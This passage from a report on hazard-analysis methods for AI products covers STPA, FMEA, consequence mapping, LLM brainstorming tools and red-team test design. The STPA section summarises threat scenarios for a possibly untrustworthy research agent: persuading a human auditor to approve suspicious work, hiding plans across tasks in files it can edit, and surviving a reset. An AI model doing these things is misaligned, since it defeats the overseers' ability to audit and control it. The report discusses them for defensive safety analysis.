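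The command here is "refund this order". The agent could fail to send it for a parcel that has really gone, send it for a parcel that is only late, or send it before the courier has finished looking. (Duration makes no sense for a single payment, though it would for a manager's order to suspend refunds.)

The analysts can explain why the agent might refund a late parcel by using four conditions that Dobbe takes from Leveson's work. A controller needs a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process and a model of how the process works. The refund agent has a goal and can send money. But it can observe only the courier's status, and it treats a "lost" parcel as one that will never arrive. It gets no update when the courier scans a "lost" parcel again. The analysts have now found the snow failure, although no part broke. They can make the agent wait for an employee whenever the number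 of lost parcels jumps, and ask the courier to report parcels that turn up.

STPA analysts can examine only the commands on their diagram. If the shop's warehouse sends out replacements through a separate tool missing from the diagram, a customer could receive both a refund and a new coffee machine, and no question about the refund command would lead the analysts to that tool.

The warehouse supervisor, who remembers last winter, might have mentioned snow in the first minute of a premortem, or with no method at all.

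### STPA on an AI company's research agent

The most detailed application to advanced AI is *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Mylius analysed a language model agent that helps an AI company's own staff with research. The agent can read and change valuable code and use web pages, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. He looked for ways the agent could send the company's secrets to outsiders.

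He took the scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case, by Korbak and colleagues, for an agent that might be working against its developers. His diagram includes the agent and the software around it, a weaker model that checks its work, an automated review of file requests, a human auditor and the team that can shut everything down. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, then followed one loss and one hazard through to the end. From the resulting unsafe commands he chose four as a cross-section and worked out a scenario for each:

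- The security team detects a leak but delays the shutdown, because managers want an important piece of research finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them.
- A software bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nobody has a way to confirm that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have found suspicious.
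- The agent stores information in files it has permission to change, and so carries plans from one task to the next.

For each scenario, Mylius lists several contributing causes. The persuasion scenario, for example, requires both a channel through which the agent can reach the auditor and an auditor who can be persuaded. An engineer checking the software would probably consider only the channel, while a manager thinking about staff would probably consider only the auditor. Showing both causes on one diagram makes it easier to see that they combine.

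Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He can say only "may" because he had no comparison group of experts working without STPA. Instead, he compared his results with the safety case sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive. Starting from a finished document also favoured STPA, because anything he noticed that wasn't in it counted as an addition. A careful second reader with no method would probably have added something too. Nobody tested whether the scenarios could happen in a real company, so the study measures neither recall nor precision.

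It does show that one analyst can apply STPA to a language model agent and find specific failures that a company could test. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. He argues that the method helps because asking four questions about each command breaks a large search into small ones. That is plausible, but it is an argument about how the method ought to work.

He also reports a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They identified defects, and according to Google, the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if somebody had done it at the start. This is better evidence than the worked example because it concerns a real system and real incidents. But the estimate depends on a judgment made afterwards about what engineers would have done with the findings.

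Mylius recommends that AI companies run their own pilot, in which one or two people would analyse a single threat, compare the results with the risks the company already knows about, and record the cost. The pilot would show whether STPA finds risks missing from the company's list, but not whether colleagues working without STPA would have found as many in the same time.

### What AI companies publish about their methods

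The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. Mylius found that these frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe any structured hazard analysis in detail.

A larger review supports him. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Every company scored between 0 and 10% for having a process to discover unknown kinds of risk. Most of the frameworks were vague, but Meta published specific threat scenarios and committed to mapping the causal pathways that could lead to each catastrophe. This earned it 41% for risk modelling, the highest score on that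 measure.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a company that runs excellent hazard analyses in private could score zero. They also assessed the version of Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 revision.

OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Framework* states that OpenAI uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks. It lists the people OpenAI consults and the four categories of risk the company arrived at, but names no method of hazard analysis, so readers can't tell whether these processes resemble STPA or are simply organized discussions.

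OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September 2026. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, such as sandboxes during research and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model. Safety cases organise an argument, and safeguards defend against dangers already identified. Both are useful, but neither requires a systematic search for dangers that nobody has thought of.

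Mylius's observation therefore still fits OpenAI's public framework in late 2026, and most of the twelve frameworks in the review. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and offered to help develop better ones.

### Which engineering method finds more

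Companies choosing a method can consult one small experiment on software. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared FMEA and STPA with fault trees in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. To build a fault tree, analysts put a failure at the top and work down through the events that could cause it, marking whether any one event is enough or several must happen together. They stop at basic events and identify the smallest combinations of them that would cause the failure.

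The researchers recruited 21 engineering and computing students and randomly divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Across the three groups, each method was used once on each system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. Each group finished by agreeing on a list of safety requirements for the software.

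| Mean result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the "recall" in the first row by dividing the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three, so the percentages add up to 100. The figures show which method produced the most requirements, not what share of the real dangers each one found. If all three methods had produced the same ten requirements, each would have scored 33%, even if those ten covered every danger in the system. Nobody checked the requirements against known faults.

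STPA's lead also shrinks when adjusted for time. Its lists were 36% longer than the FMEA lists but took 23% more time, so STPA produced only about 10% more requirements per minute. However, the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have produced more requirements in a longer session.

The second row suggests that STPA's extra requirements were not simply repeats, since they covered more types of problem. But the researchers took their list of types partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may favour the method she invented. The differences in list length were statistically significant, but students produced only nine lists, three for each method, which is a weak basis for predicting what professionals would do.

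The students did not find STPA significantly harder to understand or use than the other methods. This is relevant to the common complaint that STPA is too elaborate for a fast-moving company, although the classroom exercise was about train doors, which require a much simpler diagram than an AI company does.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 comparison in which Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. Leveson's team found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations. The result fits the theory behind STPA, but the method's inventor ran the comparison, and the STPA analysis came second, so it could improve on the first.

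For machine learning, the evidence consists mainly of demonstrations. In 2024 Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon applied STPA to three kinds of system, based on linear regression, reinforcement learning and generative language models. They concluded that its main steps carry over to AI with a few adaptations. Their work shows that a method from aerospace can make sense for a system whose designers can't fully explain its behaviour, but not whether STPA would find more failures than a company's own engineers do now.

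None of these studies included people who simply wrote down what could go wrong. The studies can help a team that has decided to use an engineering method choose which one, but they don't show whether the team needs one.

### Language models as hazard analysts

Mylius suggests that structured analysis is also easier to hand to a language model than a vague request to find risks, because it divides the work into small, documented questions. A shop could have a model fill in 70 HAZOP cells in a few minutes.

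In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on part of this kind of work. They collected 3,000 cases from the car industry in which a car produces driving force when it shouldn't. Certified engineers had analysed each case in workshops. The models received the malfunction and the circumstances, such as the road, weather and speeds, and had to describe the dangerous event and who was at risk. The models then rated how often the situation occurs, how severe the harm would be and whether the people involved could control it. The car industry's safety standard uses those three ratings to determine how strict the safety requirements must be.

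The models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but poor at explaining how the danger would arise in the particular circumstances. The best model scored 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with the engineers' causal account. The researchers describe the models' accounts as plausible, which makes the low score more worrying, because a tired reviewer may accept a plausible account that leaves out the circumstance that matters.

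The models did no better at rating the danger. Wu and colleagues scored them with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each risk level and weights every level equally, so a model can't do well just by choosing the most common level. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made the ratings worse. The share of cases needing special safety measures that the models classified as needing none rose from 14.9% without written reasoning to 41.0% with it. One of the main sources of error was misjudging whether people could control the situation, so the reasoning may have led the models to assume that a driver would react in time.

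Newer models have overtaken the nine in this test. A more lasting limitation is that the researchers told the models what had failed, so the test measures how well a model can elaborate and rate a known failure mode, not whether it can find new ones. For now, the shop could reasonably let a model propose entries for its HAZOP table, since a person can reject a bad suggestion in seconds, but it shouldn't let the model decide which entries are harmless.

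### Reminders on building sites

Unlike the software studies, construction research includes a comparison with what experienced workers notice without a prompt. Crews often meet before a job to discuss its dangers. In a field trial published in 2014, Alex Albert, Matthew Hallowell and Brian Kleiner gave crews a set of reminders based on sources of energy, including gravity, motion, electricity, pressure, heat and chemicals.

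The researchers introduced the reminders to different crews at different times, and crews became better at recognising hazards after the reminders arrived. This is good evidence that the programme helped, because a recent accident or a new site manager would probably have affected every crew at once. The programme also included a way to assess and improve the crews' meetings, so the reminders may not explain all of the improvement. Crews that know researchers are counting hazards may also try harder.

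The trial still supports the basic idea behind guide words. People who do dangerous work every day overlook hazards they would recognise at once if reminded, and a short list can remind them. A crew lifting a steel beam will think of gravity without help, but may need a reminder about the pressurised hose beside it.

Physical hazards are unusually well suited to this approach. Most injuries on a building site occur when some form of energy reaches a person's body, and there are only about ten forms to remember. Workers can also look around for each one, for example by searching for cables when the reminder is "electricity".

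Language models have no equally short list. They cause harm through what they lead people to believe, what other software does with their output and what they have permission to change. An engineer can't spot "misleading text" by looking around a room. Guide words such as "late" apply to almost any system, so they give less specific help than "electricity" gives a builder.

The shop can get closer to the builders' list by asking what its agent can move or promise. A refund agent can move money, goods and personal data, and it can make promises. Under "money", the team would list every way value can leave the shop, including card refunds, gift cards, discount codes and waived delivery fees. It could then check each one against the agent's permissions. This works because the agent has a narrow job, but nobody has run the building-site trial with a list like this.

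### The branches nobody misses

A list of prompts helps people think of the items on it. In a series of experiments from 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied how well people account for possibilities that a list leaves out. They showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, and a final branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch.

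Other participants saw a shortened tree. One version left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so participants should have raised that branch's share by the total that people who saw the full tree gave to the missing branches.

| Share assigned to "all other problems" | Actual estimate | Estimate needed to cover the missing branches |
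|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 8% | – |
| Tree without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Tree without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 23% | 61% |

People who saw the first shortened tree added about 6 percentage points to the last branch when they should have added 39, or roughly a sixth of what was missing. With the other version, which lacked even the battery, the share was a little over a quarter. Telling people to consider whether the tree was complete helped only somewhat, and experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

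Some of this may be a matter of classification. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people redefine the remaining branches, for instance by counting an ignition fault as a kind of battery trouble. Somebody who does this has still thought of the ignition. The experiments also asked for percentages, not new branches, so a mechanic who gave "other" too small a share might still have named the starter motor if asked what else could go wrong.

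The result applies most directly to people who review a finished analysis. An engineer who builds a fault tree has to think about what belongs in it, but the manager who approves it is in much the same position as the participants, who were given shortened trees. If a whole branch is missing, the manager will probably feel about as confident as if it were there.

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA can all produce this effect. A completed table shows that the team considered every combination of the rows and columns it chose, but it can't show that a row is missing. The shop's analysts might fill in 70 cells about card refunds without noticing that the agent can also issue gift cards, and the full table would make the launch look safer than half a page of rough notes about possible failures would.

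Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that an analysis has covered every significant risk. But a method can provide that certainty only for what its diagram includes. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains why it is hard to decide where a system's boundary should be. Engineers who draw it too narrowly leave out risks they are responsible for, but if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. Long adds that safety arguments usually concern intended use, not attacks. That convention would exclude the shop's fraudsters from the analysis.

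The list of losses also limits what the analysis covers. In Mylius's example, all six losses fall on the AI company, including stolen secrets, fines and damage to its reputation. He chose them for a demonstration and notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as harm to national security. A company that copied his list unchanged could fill in every later table correctly without considering harm to anyone else.

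Dobbe describes a case in which such an omission was disastrous. Dutch authorities used a risk classification system to administer childcare benefits, and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt or lost their homes. Dobbe argues that a model of the process should have included what a false accusation does to a family. If the analysts' diagram had ended at the decision to investigate, a wrong accusation would have looked like a database error. The analysts would then have had no reason to look for the missing feedback from wrongly accused families.

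The shop can test its table before relying on it. The fraud manager, the warehouse supervisor and someone who handles customer complaints should each write down a few failures before they see the diagram, then try to place each one in the table. If the supervisor has written "we refund the customer and send a replacement as well", and no row mentions replacements, the analysts have found a missing branch. They should add the replacement tool to the diagram and ask all their questions about it, since it may have other failures that nobody has looked for.

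## Mapping consequences and affected people, with and without language models

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA start from a description of the system, so they can overlook harm to people the description leaves out. In consequence mapping, a team instead assumes that the product works and sells, then considers how it would affect the world around it and who could get hurt. Two workshop studies from 2026 applied this idea to AI products, and in both, teams wrote longer lists of harms when a language model helped them. Nobody checked whether those harms were real, and the studies don't show that consequence mapping works better than ordinary brainstorming.

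### Rings, personas and lists of people

In a Futures Wheel, a group writes a change in the middle of a large sheet and asks, "If this occurs, what happens next?" The answers form a ring of first-order consequences. The group asks the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, and repeats the process for a third. In the version Jerome Glenn describes, the group writes down a first-order consequence only if everyone agrees it is plausible.

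The online shop could write "The refund agent pays lost-parcel claims within a minute" in the middle. One chain might run like this:

1. Customers report more parcels as lost, because a claim now takes no effort.
2. The courier company responds to the rising losses by docking drivers' pay for each one.
3. Drivers stop delivering to a tower block with many claims, and honest residents there can no longer shop online.

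No test of the agent would reveal this harm, because the agent does its job throughout and the people who suffer may never talk to it. But each step in the chain is a guess. If each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the residents have a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, chance of losing their deliveries. People can easily miss how much the probability falls, because at each ring they judge only whether the next step sounds reasonable. The shop can at least check the middle of the chain before launch by asking the courier company whether it charges drivers for lost parcels.

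The unanimity rule keeps out nonsense, but it also lets any one participant keep a consequence off the sheet. An engineer who has never met a courier could block one that the warehouse supervisor knows is likely. In a premortem, by contrast, the leader records every reason participants give for the imagined failure.

In empathy mapping, the team picks a person the product affects and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. A courier driver, for example, might see an app that counts lost parcels against her, and might protect herself by photographing every doorway, including whoever opens the door. The team has then found a privacy problem that the refund policy doesn't cover. However, office staff may only be guessing at what the driver's life is like, and a short conversation with a real driver might correct much of the map.

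A stakeholder list is simpler still. The team names everyone who builds, uses, pays for or could suffer from the product, and considers how it could harm each of them. It can extend the list by asking who else each person deals with. For example, a customer deals with a bank that handles disputed payments, and the bank has staff who investigate odd refunds.

### Ten workshops on a chatbot and a kidney system

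Jarod Govers, Sanja Šćepanović and Daniele Quercia tested the Futures Wheel and empathy mapping, with and without AI help, in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They held five workshops to design the software and ten to evaluate it. The evaluation workshops had 54 participants, all with degrees, in teams of four to seven. Six teams considered a companion chatbot for emotional support, and four considered a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants.

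Each team spent 105 minutes imagining that it worked for the company that makes the product. Its members listed possible impacts, sorted them into benefits and risks, and proposed ways to reduce the risks. The impacts had to be specific enough for a developer to act on. "Mental health" was too vague, but a "sycophantic" relationship with the chatbot was acceptable.

Two of the chatbot teams used the Futures Wheel, two used empathy mapping and two brainstormed freely on a blank canvas. One team in each pair had AI help. The kidney teams used only the Futures Wheel and empathy mapping, with one assisted and one unassisted team for each method.

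The help came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. An early version of the tool posted its own ideas every few minutes, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising". In the final version, the model mostly responded only when asked. It could give a hint of three to five words, write a risk, group the team's notes or look up real incidents. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or running out of time, and fewer than a quarter of their ideas came directly from it.

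| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| **All entries** | **242** | **163** | **138** | **98** |
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |

Govers and colleagues report that assisted teams generated 48% more impacts for the chatbot and 22% more for the kidney system. The 48% counts benefits, risks and mitigations together. Risks matter most for finding failure modes, and assisted teams listed 20% more of them for the chatbot. For the kidney system, the 22% matches only the increase in benefits. Total entries rose by 41% and risks by 10%, but the assisted teams had three more people and listed fewer risks per person (3.3 against 3.8).

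Five raters who worked in law or AI engineering then scored every entry. They rated the assisted teams' chatbot risks as more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30). Novelty scores were nearly the same, at 1.83 against 1.80 on a three-point scale. For the kidney system, the risks did not differ significantly in plausibility, severity or novelty, but the raters judged the assisted teams' risks more specific to the product.

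These comparisons depend on very few conversations. The chatbot had three assisted and three unassisted teams, and the kidney system had two of each, so one unusually talkative group could account for much of a difference. The statistical model that Govers and colleagues describe has no term for the team, so it treats 96 risks from three conversations as 96 independent pieces of evidence. This makes the differences look more certain than they are.

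The researchers also noticed that the risks the model generated were mostly about what AI systems can and can't do, while those people came up with were more about society and the long term. If that holds more widely, a language model is least helpful with the harms that consequence mapping is supposed to find. The shop's engineers can already think of ways a model could give wrong answers, but they need more help anticipating consequences like the tower block.

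Among the chatbot teams, members of assisted teams ended up less anxious than members of unassisted ones (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97), even though they had listed more risks. One participant reported "not seeing these risks as unmanageable or insurmountable". Their more positive view could be a reasonable response to having more mitigations on the board, or false comfort from having filled it. In experiments on premortems, listing reasons for failure lowered people's confidence, so a team's mood after an exercise may depend as much on how the exercise ends as on how risky the product is.

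### Structure without AI help

For organisations without such a tool, the important comparison is between the structured teams and the free-form team when none of them had AI help. Govers and colleagues write that the chatbot workshops showed a "clear advantage" for structured methods, and they dropped free-form brainstorming from the kidney workshops for that reason. But they never compare the methods among unassisted teams alone. An appendix gives these results for chatbot risks by method, mixing assisted and unassisted teams:

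| | Risks listed | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Empathy mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 1.80 |

Empathy mapping scored higher than free-form brainstorming on every rating here. Raters found the Futures Wheel's risks slightly more severe than the free-form ones, but less plausible in all three rings.

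The counts are hard to interpret because they add up to 256 risks, although the six evaluation teams listed only 176. They apparently include the earlier design workshops. If they cover all eleven chatbot workshops, three teams brainstormed freely, four used empathy mapping and four used the Futures Wheel. Futures Wheel teams would then have averaged about 28 risks each, compared with about 22 for free-form teams and slightly fewer, about 20, for empathy-mapping teams.

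The evaluation had only one unassisted chatbot team for each method, with four or five members, so a difference between methods could just be a difference between teams. The study therefore doesn't test whether structure helps when people work without AI, and a separate table for the unassisted teams would not have changed that. It gives some reason to try empathy mapping, but little reason to think that a Futures Wheel finds better risks than a blank sheet.

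### A different list to start from

People who brainstorm risks from scratch often spend their time on familiar worries such as privacy. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tried to get teams past these worries by giving them a list of risks written by language models playing different stakeholders.

Their software starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other people who affect the product or are affected by it. The software merges near-duplicates and repeats the process with the new roles. It then links the roles in a network, and the model suggests risks from each role after reading those suggested from neighbouring roles. Finally, the software ranks the risks, favouring those from roles that connect groups with few other links between them. In a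 test on a companion chatbot, the model playing a parent warned that users might rely on the chatbot so much that their social lives suffered, while the model playing a product manager raised possible problems with compatibility with existing infrastructure.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams of three or four. Six teams received a report with risks from the network. The other five received a report with the same number of risks from AI practitioners who had taken part in earlier brainstorming workshops. Every team then filled in a Futures Wheel about a companion chatbot.

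| Average risks per team | Started from practitioners' risks | Started from the network's risks |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| **Total** | **15.6** | **21.1** |

The whole gain came from second- and third-order consequences. But both groups used the Futures Wheel, so the trial compares only their starting lists. It can't show that the wheel works better than free brainstorming, or that either list works better than none. Zhou and colleagues also report no significance tests, and with five teams in one group and six in the other, a few energetic people could have produced much of the difference.

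The wording of the two lists suggests another explanation. Many of the network's risks describe an event that could happen to somebody, such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly", and a story like that is easy to continue. The practitioners' list includes "Difficulties in legislating effectively", which is much harder for a team of young chatbot users to develop. If concrete wording made the difference, rewriting the practitioners' risks in an afternoon could give the same benefit without simulating any stakeholders.

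The lists also seem to have steered teams towards particular topics. The network's report contained many failures of the chatbot itself, such as missing the signs of a crisis. Teams that read it listed 3.5 failures of this general kind on average, while the other teams listed none. The practitioners' report mentioned hacks and data breaches, and teams that read it listed slightly more privacy and security risks (1.5 versus 1.0). People who saw the shortened fault trees similarly neglected the missing branches. A starting list can help people get past the obvious risks, but it may also determine which other risks they think about.

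Before this trial, Zhou and colleagues compared the network with simpler ways of prompting a model. The version of the network that scored highest for novelty got 3.48 out of 5, compared with 2.32 for a single prompt to one model and 2.98 for a group of simulated stakeholders without the network.

For scoring, the researchers matched the models' risks to 244 that practitioners had already named, and used only the 108 practitioner risks that had a match. A risk that no practitioner had thought of could not earn a score, so even the "novel" risks were ones that some practitioner had thought of. The systems together reproduced only 44% of the risks that 45 people had come up with (108 of 244), so the shop shouldn't replace its own list with a generated one.

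The results do suggest a simple technique, which is to extend the list of people involved. Novelty rose from 2.36 when the software used only its five original roles to 3.48 when it kept adding roles for other people involved. With the longer list but random links in place of the designed network, novelty fell only to 3.22. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the longer list, which a human team can write without the software. This conclusion rests on the same flawed scores, but the technique takes little effort to try.

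The two workshop studies are not independent, because Quercia worked on both and the practitioners' risks came from the same programme of workshops as the first study. Both examined a companion chatbot, which most people can imagine using. The results were weaker for the kidney system, so the gains may not carry over to specialised products.

### Tools that write harms or find old ones

Developers can use several tools to identify possible harms without holding a workshop. Zana Buçinca and colleagues released one of these, AHA!, in 2023. It takes a description of how an organisation plans to use an AI system and has language models write examples of harm to different stakeholders.

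*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool built into the software that developers use to write instructions for a language model. The tool compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports about AI failures and shows a warning symbol, which is more prominent when more of the reports are similar. Clicking the symbol shows these reports and possible uses of the product, including risky ones and misuse. The developer can then open a tree in which a language model suggests stakeholders for each use and harms for each stakeholder, and can edit or delete any of them.

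The warning symbol treats similarity to past incidents as a sign of risk. This is sensible for familiar products, but a product unlike anything in the news would get little or no warning, however dangerous it was. The shop's refund agent would probably trigger the warning, because many companies have tried customer service chatbots. The tower block might never come up, because no headline would connect a refund agent to a courier's pay.

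To evaluate *Farsight*, researchers asked 42 Google employees to list harms unaided, then with one of two versions of the tool or a written guide, and then unaided again for a different product. Other studies of such tools could include a task like the last one, which can show what people have learned rather than what the tool wrote for them.

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to extract about 5,700 undesirable consequences of technology from articles in outlets such as WIRED and The Verge, and to sort them by the part of life they affect. Nine computer science researchers used the resulting catalogue to list consequences in a broad field such as social media. On average, they added seven to those they had already listed from memory and an online search. In a second study, six researchers took less than 15 minutes on average to find several consequences relevant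 to their own projects.

Every item in the catalogue describes something an article reported, which is an advantage over harms that a model makes up. But the seven extra items don't show that the researchers became better at foresight, because they were listing consequences with a catalogue of consequences in front of them. And a harm that occurred on a social network may be impossible in the product somebody is building now.

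Deciding whether an old failure could happen again in a new product is the job of RiskLens, which Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built from 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. A language model describes each product and each incident in terms of eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the target users. The tool then scores every incident for a given product:

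Score = σ(weights of the features that match + weight of text similarity × text similarity + a constant)

The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A match on the type of technology has a weight of 1.18, more than twice the 0.49 for a match on how users interact with the product. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with invented scenarios of how it could recur in the new product and suggestions for preventing it.

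For a digital wallet called Fryda, RiskLens recommended an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A simpler method that compared only the wording of the descriptions recommended a dispute about the images Adobe had used to train a model. The privacy breach is more useful to a company that stores people's receipts. It would also be useful to the shop, since the refund agent can read every customer's orders.

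Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 products. A judge preferred the incident from RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). On products from the following twenty months, RiskLens won 128 of 150 (85.3%). The researchers then added 13 features that users had asked for, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and its win rate rose to 91.4%. They had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the users' comments, so the rise doesn't show how much the new features helped.

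GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the pairs. The researchers had trained RiskLens on 50,000 relevance ratings from GPT-4o, but its rival had not been trained on them, so GPT-4o was likely to prefer RiskLens. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is reassuring, but the check was small, and judges from outside the team would have provided stronger evidence.

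In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and revised the plan if they wanted to. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and rigour. One participant said the sources made a decision "feel more defensible", though a plan can become easier to defend without becoming more accurate. Nobody else rated the plans. There was also no control group, so an extra hour of thinking might have helped as much.

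*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) also uses past cases, but condenses 774 of them into seven charts that help a team compare how well a model would have to perform with how well it realistically can. For instance, moderate accuracy is enough to transcribe a voicemail but not a court hearing. The collection has an advantage over an incident database because it includes hundreds of ordinary applications as well as 261 cases of harm. A catalogue of failures alone can't show which features are more common in products that fail. However, the collection leaves out deliberate misuse, so the shop would need another way to anticipate fraud.

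### What a longer list is worth

In all of these studies, the researchers counted entries, asked people or models to rate them, or asked users how they felt. Counts can show that a tool added nothing to a team's list, and therefore no real harms, and ratings can weed out impossible entries. But a longer list contains more real harms only if the quality of the entries doesn't drop too much.

If 40% of the risks from the teams with the practitioners' list were real, each team would have found about 6.2 real risks. The teams with the network's list wrote 21.1 risks each, so they would have found more real risks only if at least 30% of theirs were real. A fairly modest drop in precision would therefore eliminate the gain. Such a drop is quite possible, because all the extra risks were in the outer rings, and the raters in the first study found risks less plausible the further they were from the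 centre. For the kidney system, plausibility fell from 3.79 in the first ring to 2.72 in the third, although the third ring had only six entries.

The ratings can't show whether these methods find real failure modes, because nobody knows how often harms rated 4 for plausibility occur compared with harms rated 3. Researchers could find out by asking people to rate possible harms from products that launched years ago, without telling them what happened, and then checking which harms occurred.

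Tang and colleagues already have much of the material for a test of this kind. Their first collection of incidents ends in October 2024, and they later added 1,688 newer ones. They used newer products to compare recommendations, with GPT-4o as the judge. They could also take older products that later appeared in an incident report and check whether a list built only from earlier incidents included the failure. The language model would have to predate those incidents too, or it might reproduce them from its training data. Small products seldom make the news, so a missing report would not mean that a warning was wrong.

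The shop can do something similar by dating its list, locking it, and comparing it with complaints six months after launch. It should also account for harms that the warnings helped prevent. If the courier company agrees to stop docking drivers' pay, the residents of the tower block keep their deliveries, and by counting only harms that occurred, the shop would record its best warning as a false alarm. The team should note beforehand what would show that a warning was sound, such as a clause about lost parcels in the drivers' contract, and check it before changing anything.

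## Using structure to direct red teaming

Premortems, hazard tables and consequence maps produce lists of things that might go wrong, but most studies of these methods don't test whether the listed failures happen. Red teaming can show which ones are real and find failures that nobody listed. A team therefore has to decide how much testing time to spend on its list and how much to let testers explore freely. Working from a list shows what the team has and hasn't tested, but there is little evidence that it helps testers find more. In one large experiment, an automated tester that could read the results of a fixed set of scenarios found slightly less than one that couldn't.

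### From a hazard to a test

A hazard is usually too broad to test as it stands. In one story from the shop's premortem, an agent told a customer that a $450 refund was approved, when it could only pass the case on. The hazard is that the agent can promise money it has no authority to pay. A tester given only that sentence could chat with the agent for an afternoon and report that it seemed fine. To get a result that a colleague can check, the team has to settle four things before testing starts.

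| Part of the test | For the unauthorised promise |
|---|---|
| Condition | A customer claims $450 for a lost parcel and asks twice whether the refund is approved. No employee has looked at the case yet. |
| Expected failure | The agent writes something a reasonable customer would take as a yes. "A colleague will decide" is acceptable. "You'll have your money by Friday" is a failure. |
| Measurement | The share of conversations that contain such a promise. Two employees read each one without knowing which version of the agent wrote it. |
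| Stopping rule | Stop after 299 conversations or at the third promise, whichever comes first. |

The number is 299 because an agent that makes a false promise in 1% of these conversations has just under a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of getting through that many without one. If the shop sees no false promises in 299 conversations, it can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the highest failure rate that a clean run can't rule out at that confidence is about 3 divided by the number of conversations. Twenty clean conversations are weak evidence, since an agent that fails 5% of the time would produce them 36% of the time.

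The team should set the stopping rule in advance, because testers who can stop whenever they like may stop after a run of good results. By the third promise, the team knows the agent needs work. After a repair, the count returns to zero because the earlier conversations tested a different agent.

This arithmetic is valid only if the conversations are independent and resemble those of real customers. If a tester rewords one message 299 times, the result is closer to one test than to 299 independent tests.

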